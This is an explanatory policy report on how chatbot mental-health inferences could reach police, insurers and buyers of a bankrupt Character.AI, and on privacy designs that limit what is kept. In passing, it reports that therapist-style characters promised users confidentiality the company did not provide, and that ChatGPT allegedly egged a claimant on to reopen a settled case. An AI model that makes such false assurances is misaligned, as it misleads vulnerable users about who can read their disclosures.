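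*Chatrie* is about location, so it cannot fully settle how the Fourth Amendment treats words. But police could use a similar warrant to ask OpenAI for every account in a town that its system had flagged for violent intent in the month before a shooting. If OpenAI had stored those flags, it could produce the list in minutes, and most of the people on it would probably have done nothing. Otherwise, it would have to search everybody's conversations, which a judge might well find excessive.

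## Colorado's insurance law and the use of inferred mental health by insurers

Insurers have more use for mental health inferences than most businesses, because serious depression raises the chance that a person will die early or stop working. A life insurer might charge an applicant more or refuse coverage if it learned that the applicant cries on the commute. Colorado was early to regulate the outside data that insurers use in such decisions, but its rules do less about mental health than they first appear to.

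### What Colorado regulates

The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), better known as SB 21-169, forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly on grounds such as race, sex or disability, or to use outside data or predictive models in a way that does so. The state's insurance commissioner adopts the detailed rules on such data and models for each type of insurance.

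"External consumer data" means information that an insurer uses to supplement its traditional ways of judging risk. The statute's examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchases and court records. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) adds biometric data, data from internet-connected devices, and risk scores that the insurer or another company derives from any of these. The regulation has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to private car insurance and health plans since October 2025.

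An insurer that uses such data must keep an inventory of every source and model, and its board must oversee their use. It must ensure that the data are "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for their purpose, and it remains responsible for what its suppliers provide. If the data lead to a decision against someone, the insurer must give that person enough information to respond. Each year, an officer signs a compliance report of up to ten pages.

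Insurers are also supposed to test their models for discrimination, but Colorado has not yet told them how. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that insurers need not describe quantitative testing in their annual reports until the state adopts testing rules. The state renewed this waiver in June 2026. A draft rule for life insurers (summarised in Mayer Brown 2023) would have required annual tests only for discrimination by race or ethnicity.

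### Would a purchased mental health score count?

Suppose a life insurer in Denver buys a score from a data broker that estimates each applicant's likelihood of depression from chatbot conversations. Colorado's list does not mention chatbots, but it is not exhaustive, and the definition covers any source that supplements or replaces traditional factors. The score would almost certainly count as external consumer data, so the insurer would have to include it in the inventory and be able to justify it.

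The score may still be legal. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), a data source discriminates unfairly if it correlates with a protected characteristic and leads to worse outcomes for that group than the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain. Disability is a protected characteristic, and serious depression can be a disability. But if people with high scores die earlier, the insurer may charge them more, as long as the increase roughly matches the extra risk.

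The insurer could also rely on an exception for medical, disability or "behavioral information" about an individual that has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to the risk of death or illness. The exception clearly covers a history of treatment for depression. It should probably not cover a broker's guess, because almost any lifestyle score could then be exempt from the statute, but no court appears to have decided the question.

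The regulation protects people with depression even less than the statute does, because it requires insurers to look only for racial discrimination. An insurer can comply with it today without checking how its depression score treats people who have depression. In testimony kept by the Colorado General Assembly (2021), the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition objected that legislators had removed the word "disability" from the bill that became the statute. The final version restored it.

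A newer Colorado law, SB 26-189, will not help much. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law gives people notice, and in some cases human review, when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. But in the text published by the Colorado General Assembly, insurers subject to the 2021 law count as already complying. Even when dealing with other companies, people's right to correct inaccurate data does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores".

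Other regulators are looking at insurers' models. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, is expanding a pilot for evaluating insurers' AI (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*).

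### What each type of insurer may consider

In most of the US, the type of insurance matters more than the source of the information.

| Type of insurance | May mental health affect the price or the decision to offer cover? | Does Colorado's regulation apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and small-employer health plans | No | Yes |
| Individual life insurance | Generally yes | Yes |
| Individual disability insurance | Generally yes | No |
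| Long-term care insurance | Generally yes | No |
| Private car insurance | Insurers do not usually ask about it | Yes |

The Affordable Care Act requires health insurers in the individual and small-employer markets to accept applicants whatever their health. These insurers may vary premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. New America warned in 2024 that mental health apps might share data with health insurers, which could then raise premiums or deny coverage. The Act prohibits both in these markets. The warning applies better to short-term health plans, which are exempt from most of the Act's rules.

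A health insurer could still use an inference in other ways, such as advertising less to people who seem depressed or examining their requests for treatment more closely. Colorado's statute covers both marketing and the review of treatment. If an insurer uses external data in deciding to refuse treatment, the regulation requires a health care provider acting for the insurer to take ultimate responsibility for the decision.

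Life, disability and long-term care insurers may generally ask about diagnoses, treatment and suicide attempts, though state laws usually require them to have an actuarial reason for treating applicants differently. Of these three, Colorado's regulation covers only life insurers, and only for policies they sell to individuals.

### When the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that regularly compile or evaluate information about people and sell it for decisions about their eligibility for credit, jobs or personal insurance. The information can concern someone's "personal characteristics" or "mode of living", so the Act would cover a depression score that a broker sells to life insurers for assessing applicants. The FTC took a similar view of prescription histories in 2007, when it settled with Milliman and Ingenix, which sold them to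 insurers.

The broker would then have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people their files and investigate disputes. An insurer that charged someone more because of the score would have to tell them and name the broker.

The Act also requires a person's consent before a broker includes medical information in a report for an insurer. It defines medical information as data about someone's health that come from a health care provider or from "the consumer". A score based on what a person typed to a chatbot should meet this definition, but one based on shopping might not, because the data come from a shop.

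The Act has two important gaps. It usually does not apply if a broker sells the same score only for marketing, although that label is unlikely to protect a broker that knows insurers are using the score to select applicants. The Act also excludes reports that contain only information about the seller's own dealings with the consumer. A chatbot company that sold its flags directly to an insurer might claim this exclusion. The exclusion probably does not apply, because "possible depression" is a judgement about a person and not a record of a transaction, but the company would have an arguable case.

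### How an inference could reach an insurer

In the first route, a chatbot company could sell mental health labels to a data broker, which could combine them with other data and sell a score to insurers. Washington's My Health My Data Act would require the user's signed authorisation for the sale to the broker. It might not apply to the sale to insurers, because it exempts information governed by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Elsewhere, the user may have to rely on the chatbot company's promises and the FTC's willingness to enforce them.

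A simpler way for life insurers to get chatbot histories would be to ask for consent in the application, as they already do for medical records. The Stored Communications Act permits disclosure with the user's consent, so it would not stop the chatbot company from sharing them. The consent would not be very free if refusing meant going without life insurance.

An insurer could also ask about mental health directly. Applicants have to answer truthfully, because an insurer can usually cancel a policy in its first two years over a false answer on an important point. Someone who has told only a chatbot about their misery can truthfully say they have never been diagnosed, and not mentioning a flag they do not know exists is not a lie. But if the form asked whether they had ever discussed suicidal thoughts with a chatbot, anyone who had would have to disclose it or risk their family's claim.

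The third route is a demand for records in a **disputed claim**. Many American life policies limit the payout if the policyholder dies by suicide within the first two years, according to Super Lawyers' *Does My Life Insurance Policy Cover Suicide?*. Colorado allows such an exclusion only for the first year. When an exclusion applies, insurers usually refund the premiums instead of paying the benefit, according to LTC News' *Why life insurance claims get denied and how to fight back*. Such disputes are uncommon. A Florida lawyer told Super Lawyers that only one or two of the roughly 100 insurance claim cases he sees each year involve a suicide exclusion.

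### An invented claim

Daniel, who lives in Denver, buys a $400,000 life policy in January and dies of an overdose in September. The coroner cannot determine whether the overdose was accidental. The insurer calls it suicide, refunds the premiums and refuses to pay his widow, Ruth, who sues. American courts generally require the insurer to prove suicide, so the insurer looks for evidence of Daniel's state of mind.

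The insurer first considers subpoenaing the chatbot company. It is unsettled whether the Stored Communications Act blocks such a subpoena, though Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that it probably does.

It is easier for the insurer to ask Ruth for the records. Colorado Lawyer describes a case in which Detroit had to produce text messages held by a pager company because the city had the right to obtain them. In another case, a judge ordered a litigant to let his email provider release his messages. If Ruth represents Daniel's estate and can get his account data, a judge could order her to get it. If she is only the beneficiary of the policy, the insurer may have to seek the records from whoever represents the estate.

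Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence*, a law firm's guide to obtaining chatbot records, advises against demanding a person's entire history, because judges are likely to find that excessive. It suggests instead asking the other side to paste a prepared prompt into the chatbot. The prompt instructs the chatbot to find conversations about subjects such as symptoms, diagnosis and treatment, then summarise its own replies. If Ruth had to do this in Daniel's account, a language model would select which of his conversations were relevant, and might draw new inferences about him.

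The work-product doctrine would not help Ruth, because Daniel was not preparing for a lawsuit when he wrote that he had not slept in a week.

The insurer obtains that message and a flag from August reading "possible suicidal intent". The flag is weaker evidence of suicide than it looks. Suppose that, of people in Daniel's situation, 60% of those who die by suicide and 30% of those who die by accidental overdose had such a flag. If suicide and accident seemed equally likely beforehand, the flag would raise the probability of suicide from 50% to only 67%. The detector's accuracy among ordinary users would be the wrong figure, because people who die of accidental overdoses are often in distress too.

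A disclosure could hurt Ruth more than the flag could. If Daniel had told the chatbot in December that he was taking antidepressants, then denied it on his application in January, the insurer could try to cancel the policy even if his death was an accident.

Insurers disputed whether deaths were suicides long before chatbots existed. United Policyholders' *Accidental death becomes suicide when insurers dodge payouts* describes how MetLife refused to pay a widow named Pierce although a medical examiner had ruled her husband's death accidental. She sued in May 2010, and two months later MetLife paid the full $224,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Chat logs would give an insurer in that position more evidence to argue from, though they might also help a family show that the person had been making plans for the future. In Britain, Legal & General can conclude that a death was suicide without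 a coroner's verdict. It considers documents the person left behind, according to Legal & General's *Does Life Insurance Cover Suicide?*, and a chat log could well be one.

### What insurers are known to have done

There appears to be no documented case of an insurer using chatbot conversations, or inferences from them, to set a price, reject an applicant or deny a claim. The closest case is a lawsuit that Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a long-term disability claim with the insurer, then tried to reopen the case. Insurance Business' *Nippon Life challenges OpenAI over role in settled claim* reports the insurer's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged her and acted as her "legal assistant and adviser". Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists the claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process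 and unlicensed legal practice, none of which depends on an inference about her mental health.

Insurers' visible interest in ChatGPT is in finding customers, as Rosanes (2026) describes in *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers*. Some can also advertise there. Neither activity shows that insurers receive anyone's conversations.

The lack of cases is only moderate evidence that insurers are not using inferred mental health. The documents that insurers give Colorado's regulator about their data sources are confidential, and people who sue an insurer cannot obtain them from the regulator. An insurer could list a depression score in its inventory without the public finding out, though under the Fair Credit Reporting Act it should tell applicants if a broker's score counted against them.

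### Fair pricing and its costs

Insurers argue that prices should reflect risk. If a life insurer had to ignore depression, people who knew they were at high risk would have more reason to buy large policies, and other policyholders would pay for the added risk. Insurance law has traditionally treated discrimination as unfair when an insurer charges different prices for the same risk. ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) reports that Colorado's definition departs from that tradition because it also considers effects on protected groups. InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* reports that the American Council of Life Insurers called the state's draft rules unworkable and predicted that they would discourage innovation.

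The argument from risk is good for a diagnosis that the applicant knows about and can contest. It is less convincing for an inference, partly because a score can be useful to an insurer even when it is wrong about most of the people it flags. In the earlier example of a suicide detector, only 12% of flagged users were at risk, but that is about 80 times the rate among all users. If each person at risk cost an insurer an extra $1,000 a year, the insurer could break even by adding about $120 to every flagged person's premium, although nearly nine in ten of them would be paying for a risk they did not have.

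Someone wrongly flagged as depressed may not know why they pay more for insurance unless a law requires the insurer to tell them, and then they would have to prove that they are not depressed. An insurer could answer that all insurance works by averages, and that careful young drivers also pay for reckless ones, but those drivers know why they pay more.

Pricing insurance by inferred mental health could also discourage people from seeking help. A person who expects a frank conversation to raise the price of life insurance might avoid confiding in a chatbot or seeing a therapist. Insurers would charge people who talked about their distress more than people who were equally distressed but did not mention it. The score would also become less useful to insurers as more people learned to keep quiet. Nobody seems to have measured how large this deterrent effect would be for chatbots. Insurers would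 bear some of the cost if people who avoided help died earlier.

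## The sale of Character.AI's user chats in bankruptcy

Buying a chatbot company is another way to obtain its mental health inferences. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and is selling its service together with users' conversations. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which pose as therapists. The service has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The court had not approved the sale by 5 December.

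### From the filing to the auction

Character.AI filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it announced that it wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets "free and clear", meaning that buyers would not take on old claims against it. Disney made the opening bid for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, which did not include user chats.

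On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for everything else, including the app, the AI models and the chats. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over some liabilities. Judge Brendan Shannon accepted the offer as a starting point on condition that Character.AI reveal who was backing the bidder, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

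By then 42 attorneys general had objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats are about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. The attorneys general asked the judge to reject the bidder and its terms, and argued that any sale must at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

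Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. The winning bid was over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). Users' information will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Judge Shannon is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around 31 December.

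Leaving out minors answers the most serious objection, but only if Character.AI knows which users are minors. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That gave teenagers a reason to claim to be older. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 presumably has an adult account with the old conversations still in it. The company also did not say in its announcement whether it will delete the accounts it leaves out of the sale.

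### How bankruptcy law treats personal data

In bankruptcy, customer records are property that a company can sell to pay its creditors. The main restriction goes back to Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list in 2000 after promising never to share it. The FTC sued, and agreed to a sale only if the buyer was in a related business and would keep the promise. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

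Since 2005, the Bankruptcy Code has restricted the sale of customers' personally identifiable information if the company told them in a policy that it would not transfer the information to outsiders, and if that policy was in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The company may sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. Before approving a sale, the court must hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, consider the circumstances of the sale, and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

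Much therefore depends on the privacy policy. In it, Character.AI told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless argued that the policy permitted the transfer. Companies commonly reserve the right to pass on data when they sell the whole business. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous". Smalley reports that the company had changed the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

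The rule depends on the policy in effect on the day of filing, so the July version applies even to earlier conversations. A company that expects to fail can therefore improve its position by rewriting its policy before it files. Consumer protection law offers a partial remedy because it can hold a company to what it told users at the time of their chats.

Some of the characters' replies also promised confidentiality. The US Trustee quoted one character that called itself "a safe, confidential space". The Consumer Federation of America wrote to Judge Shannon that another had told its testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The federation enclosed a report in which all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters tested had promised confidentiality, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026). A court would probably hesitate to treat a language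 model's improvised reply as company policy, particularly if the written policy contradicts it. The replies would be more useful as evidence in a deception case like the FTC's against BetterHelp.

The ombudsman advises the judge on what customers could lose in a sale and how to reduce the loss, but cannot block the sale. On 30 October Judge Shannon encouraged Character.AI to consider having an ombudsman but did not require one. He had ordered the appointment by 18 November, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026). The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist, to review any sale involving accounts, chats, sensitive information or AI-related assets, and she had less than three weeks before the hearing.

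Judge Shannon can refuse the sale, exclude some of the data or approve the sale on conditions, but he cannot force Smirks and Pangs to buy on terms it rejects. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract the company signed on 16 November required a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Under the contract, the order also could not impose duties the buyer had not accepted. If the judge sets stricter terms, Smirks and Pangs might withdraw, and creditors could lose money. However, Immersive Holdings has agreed to be the backup buyer, which makes it easier for the judge to insist on conditions.

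### What 23andMe's buyer had to promise

The obvious comparison is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling customers' genetic data without their consent. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale that June without requiring new consent, but the buyer, TTAM Research Institute, had accepted privacy commitments.

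| | 23andMe (2025) | Character.AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 15 million customers | More than 21 million US accounts |
| Buyer | A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder | A new company backed by an investment firm |
| Price | $305 million | Over $32 million, plus $20 million from Disney for its licence |
| Existing privacy policy | Buyer had to keep to it | No such duty in the November contract |
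| Deletion | Buyer had to honour requests, and to email customers before the sale closed | No such duty in the November contract |
| Resale | Only to an American organisation that adopted the same policy | No limit in the November contract |
| Oversight | A privacy advisory board | None announced |

By June 2025 about 1.9 million people, or 15% of 23andMe's customers, had invoked their right to have the company delete their data. TTAM also took on 23andMe's policy against giving genetic data to insurers without the customer's consent. Nothing in Character.AI's November contract would stop the buyer from offering risk scores to an insurer, though the law might.

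The states had a stronger legal position against 23andMe because several of them have statutes that specifically protect genetic data. TTAM's commitments were also relatively easy for it to make, since its founder had run 23andMe under much the same policy. Smirks and Pangs has no such history, so there is reason to ask it for more detailed commitments than TTAM gave.

### Risk scores and models

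23andMe sold inferences as well as raw data, because its reports estimated customers' risk of various diseases. Customers could read those reports, but Character.AI's users have probably never seen their risk scores, and the attorneys general do not explain what the scores measure. Some scores may reflect signs of suicidal thoughts, while others may only mean that a user broke the rules on sexual content.

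Character.AI says it is transferring the data so that users can keep access to their "accounts, characters and chat histories", which does not require hidden risk scores. The buyer could run its own classifier on the chats when it had a reason to, which weakens any argument that it needs the existing scores to protect users who were recently in crisis. Leaving the scores out of the sale would mainly keep the new owner from receiving old and possibly false labels about users.

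The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information does not fit such labels well. It covers names, email addresses and similar details, plus other information about an identified person whose disclosure will lead to "contacting or identifying" them. Read literally, it protects an email address but not the more sensitive label "high risk of self-harm", which does not identify anyone by itself. This gap matters less in Character.AI's case, because the scores are attached to accounts and the ombudsman's review covers sensitive information generally.

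The sale also includes Character.AI's AI models, which the company acknowledges training on users' conversations. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that deleting a chat does not erase what a model learned from it, and that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a model. The attorneys general want the judge to exclude models trained on the most sensitive categories of data. They cite two cases in which the FTC ordered companies to destroy models as well as data, one concerning Kurbo, a weight-loss programme that had collected information from children under 13, and the other concerning Everalbum, a photo app that had used people's faces.

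Both companies had agreed to those orders in settlements with the FTC, but no court has found that Character.AI trained its models unlawfully. Destroying the models might also leave the buyer without a working service. As a useful first step, Jones suggests examining the records that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept. These are supposed to identify where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. They might show that some models were not trained on minors' conversations, in which case the judge would not have to choose between selling all of the models and selling none.

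Users can try to delete their data before the sale closes. Character.AI lets people delete their accounts in its settings, but it does not appear to have explained whether this also erases a risk score. Washington residents can demand that a company delete inferences about their health, but the company has 45 days to respond. It might therefore not answer a 5 December request until 19 January, well after the planned closing date. Deletion also does not change the models. Similarly, 23andMe's customers could not withdraw their data from completed research.

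### Would the same promises apply?

Character.AI denies that it is selling user data "to a data buyer", and the denial has some merit. Smirks and Pangs says it will keep the service running. If the judge blocked the sale and the service shut down, users who are deeply attached to their characters would suddenly lose years of conversations, which could be very distressing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the company also told users its privacy policy would continue to protect their information.

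The attorneys general answer that nothing requires the buyer to keep that promise. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and it could pass the data to another owner without telling users or the court. Rijo found that Character.AI had given the buyer assurances about users' consent and age checks, but that these expire when the sale closes. The parties may have improved the terms since November. Excluding minors seems to be one such change, because the attorneys general were still objecting to the sale of children's chats a week before the auction.

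California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and called the planned sale illegal, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. This is doubtful for adults' data. Under California's privacy statute, transferring data to a new owner who takes over a business in bankruptcy is not a sale if the owner uses the data lawfully, and Washington's My Health My Data Act has a similar exception. The new owner would remain subject to these laws regardless of what the contract omits. But if the owner later departs from the promises under which people shared their data, California mostly requires only notice, and many states have no comparable statute.

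A condition in the sale order would be more reliable. If Smirks and Pangs intends to run the service under the existing policy, agreeing to be bound by it should be only a small burden. The company might reasonably want to be free to change details, or fear being sued over a policy that the US Trustee found ambiguous. Neither concern would justify refusing to honour deletion requests or to limit resale.

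Keeping the service running also doesn't justify transferring the data of people who have stopped using it. Character.AI has more than 21 million accounts in the US alone, but only 12 million people worldwide use it in a given month, so at least nine million American accounts must be inactive in any month unless many people use several. Judge Shannon could allow an account to be transferred only if its owner logs in and agrees, and order the company to delete the rest after a few months' notice. The buyer would still get the customers it says it wants, without the personal chats of people who left years ago.

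## Designs that limit what is inferred, kept and disclosed

A chatbot company can avoid much of the exposure in the earlier cases by storing less, or by processing conversations so that its own staff cannot read them. If Character.AI had never stored risk scores, for example, it would have none to sell. But the designs that best protect users from the company also make it hardest for the company to get help to someone in danger.

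### Storing less

ChatGPT can answer a suicidal message with a crisis line number without storing a flag that marks the user as at risk. The user avoids a lasting label, but ChatGPT normally keeps the conversation, and anyone who obtains the text can make the same inference. Without a flag, there is also nothing to connect that message to a question about sleeping tablets the next day.

ChatGPT's Temporary Chat limits how long OpenAI keeps the text of a conversation. Tronco (2026) explains in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that these conversations do not appear in the user's history, create memories or train OpenAI's models. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

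This differs from Locked Chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026. Locked Chats hides selected conversations behind a four-digit PIN, which helps if a partner picks up the user's laptop. Tronco reports that the feature adds no end-to-end encryption and does not change how long OpenAI keeps the text, although resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes the conversations and OpenAI's support team cannot recover them. On a company account, locked conversations still appear in the logs available through OpenAI's compliance system, so an employee who confides in ChatGPT at work cannot rely on the PIN to keep them private.

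Businesses can get stricter terms called zero data retention, under which the model's supplier does not keep messages after processing them. The company behind the therapy chatbot Ash has such agreements with its partners, but they do not stop it from keeping the messages itself. According to Healthcare Brew, the company named OpenAI and Anthropic in its privacy notice only after Apple began requiring apps to get explicit permission before sharing data with outside AI companies.

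### A separate space for health

A company can also keep health conversations separate from other chats. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a separate space for them in January 2026, with memories that users could view or delete. OpenAI promised "purpose-built encryption and isolation" and said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. A commentator quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* warned that the separation from ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight", especially as OpenAI was considering advertising.

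This separation did not remain complete. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a new version for American users, who can connect medical records and Apple Health. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, conversations that use these connected accounts can create memories for other chats if memory is on. OpenAI can also use these conversations to train its models, depending on the user's settings. The company still promises not to use the connected records themselves to train its foundation models or target ads.

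Suppose a user connects a record of an antidepressant prescription and asks whether the drug could be causing their insomnia. The promise covers the record but may not cover the question and ChatGPT's answer, which contain the same information. To avoid creating a memory, the user has to turn memory off or use Temporary Chat.

Even the January design would not have protected health data from legal demands, since TechRadar's *ChatGPT Health sounds promising* points out that subpoenas and discovery can reach health data in ChatGPT. A separate space might even help an opponent in a lawsuit, because a request for everything in it is narrower than a request for someone's whole history.

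### Processing that the company cannot read

The most private option is to run the model on the user's own device. Free programs such as Ollama do this with open-weight models, which anybody can download. A message about crying on the commute, for example, then never reaches a company. However, models that fit on a laptop or phone are usually less capable than those in a data centre, and may be worse at noticing hints of suicidal thoughts.

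An assistant built into a phone's operating system could create a new risk if it reads other apps. The digital rights group EFF argues that such an assistant should have access to encrypted conversations only if the user opts in.

Sealed processing tries to combine a large model with similar privacy. The best-known example is Incognito Chat, which Meta launched for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in May 2026. It relies on a "trusted execution environment", a part of a server that the hardware isolates from the server's owner. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced the technology, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) explains how it protects a conversation:

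1. The phone encrypts the message so that only the isolated environment can read it.
2. Another company relays the request, which helps hide the user's IP address from Meta.
3. The model produces its reply inside the environment.
4. When the user closes the app or locks the phone, the session ends and the system loses access to the messages.

Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that "no one — not even Meta" can read conversations in Incognito Chat. The company can still see that someone used it, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). That reveals little about the person's mental health, because people also use Incognito Chat to ask about loans or their careers.

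Users cannot see what software runs on Meta's servers, so they need a way to know that it does not copy their messages. Meta provides public logs, hosted by the internet company Cloudflare, that outsiders can use to check the system. TechRepublic reports that in May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of these logs and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 not set up at all. This does not show that Meta could read messages, but it suggests that outsiders could not properly check Meta's promise at the time.

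The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker has to attach the equipment to the server's memory. Most criminals couldn't do this, but the data centre's owner could, and sealed processing is supposed to keep the owner out. There is no sign that anyone has used the attack on Incognito Chat.

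Confer, a smaller chatbot from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* notes that people with the right skills can check the code on its servers. The company behind Confer has no large advertising business, so it has less reason than Meta to want the conversations, but Confer's users also have to trust the hardware.

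### Clinics and corrections

A design can give conversations to people with a duty of confidentiality instead of hiding them from everyone. For example, a clinic can provide a chatbot under a contract that brings it within HIPAA. In September, OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). If the system infers suicide risk, a clinician who knows the patient can assess it. But this arrangement does not help people who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a clinic or do not want anyone to know.

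Finally, companies can let people see and correct what a system has inferred about them. ChatGPT users can delete memories, and the July version of Health lets them review and update health details. OpenAI does not appear to offer similar controls for safety summaries or the flags behind its alerts. Correcting a mental health inference is harder than correcting an address, because users may have no proof that they are not depressed. A company could let them attach a note or delete the label without proof, though someone at risk might delete an accurate label.

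### Who can still learn about the user

The table shows how well each design, by itself, would keep mental health information from six groups if the company kept its promises and the technology worked.

| Design | Company staff | Advertisers | Litigants | Police | Insurers | A buyer of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stored flag | Flag only | Flag only | Flag only | Flag only | Flag only | Flag only |
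| Temporary chat | After 30 days | Partly | After 30 days, unless a court intervenes | After 30 days, unless they act sooner | After 30 days | After 30 days |
| Separate health space | No | Partly | No | No | By promise only | No |
| User's own device | Yes | Yes | No, if the user keeps the chats | No, if they can search the device | Mostly | Yes |
| Sealed server | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
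| Clinic's chatbot | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Access and correction | Only what the user deletes | Only what the user deletes | Only what the user deletes | Only what the user deletes | Only what the user deletes | Only what the user deletes |

**Temporary chats and courts.** A court order overrides a company's retention policy, as the preservation order in the New York Times case did for chats that users had deleted. A court may also require a company to record data it would not otherwise keep. In 2007 a federal judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search engine for shared files, to keep visitor data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. A company with a sealed server could reply that it cannot copy the conversations without rebuilding the system. It is unclear whether an American court would order it to rebuild.

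Encryption protects a message on its way to the server and while the server processes it, but the phone still has to display the reply in plain text for the user to read. If the app keeps a history, police with a warrant can read it if they can unlock the phone. Incognito Chat leaves less to find because its messages disappear by default, though any screenshots remain. Disappearing messages can also conflict with the duty to keep evidence, which applies once someone expects to sue.

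A clinic's chatbot can reveal more about a person to insurers than a private company's chatbot would. If the clinic files a "possible depression" flag in the patient's medical records, a life insurer that requests those records may receive it. If a chatbot company held the same flag, the insurer probably wouldn't learn of it unless it asked.

### Removing names from the text

A company that wants to keep conversations for research or training can try to remove details that identify the writer. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which it describes as a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal details. OpenAI also uses the model for Project Lily. Because anyone can download Privacy Filter, an app could run it on the user's phone and mask names before sending the message.

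Such a filter is much better at detecting phone numbers than life details that reveal who the writer is. If someone writes, "I'm the only vet on the island and I cry on the morning ferry," the sentence contains no name, address or date, but everyone on the island would know who wrote it. OpenAI reports state-of-the-art accuracy for its filter at finding personal details, but that does not measure how often a reader could still recognise the writer.

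People can sometimes be identified from what they write even after their names are removed. In a well-known example from 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname. Reporters had to do this by hand, but language models make such work cheaper. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich found that models could often infer where people lived and other personal facts from their Reddit comments, even after commercial software had removed identifying details.

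Chatbot conversations are usually longer than searches, so they probably contain more clues. Clues accumulate across a person's conversations, so a company can reduce the risk by not linking those conversations to each other. But it then cannot study how someone's state of mind changes over time.

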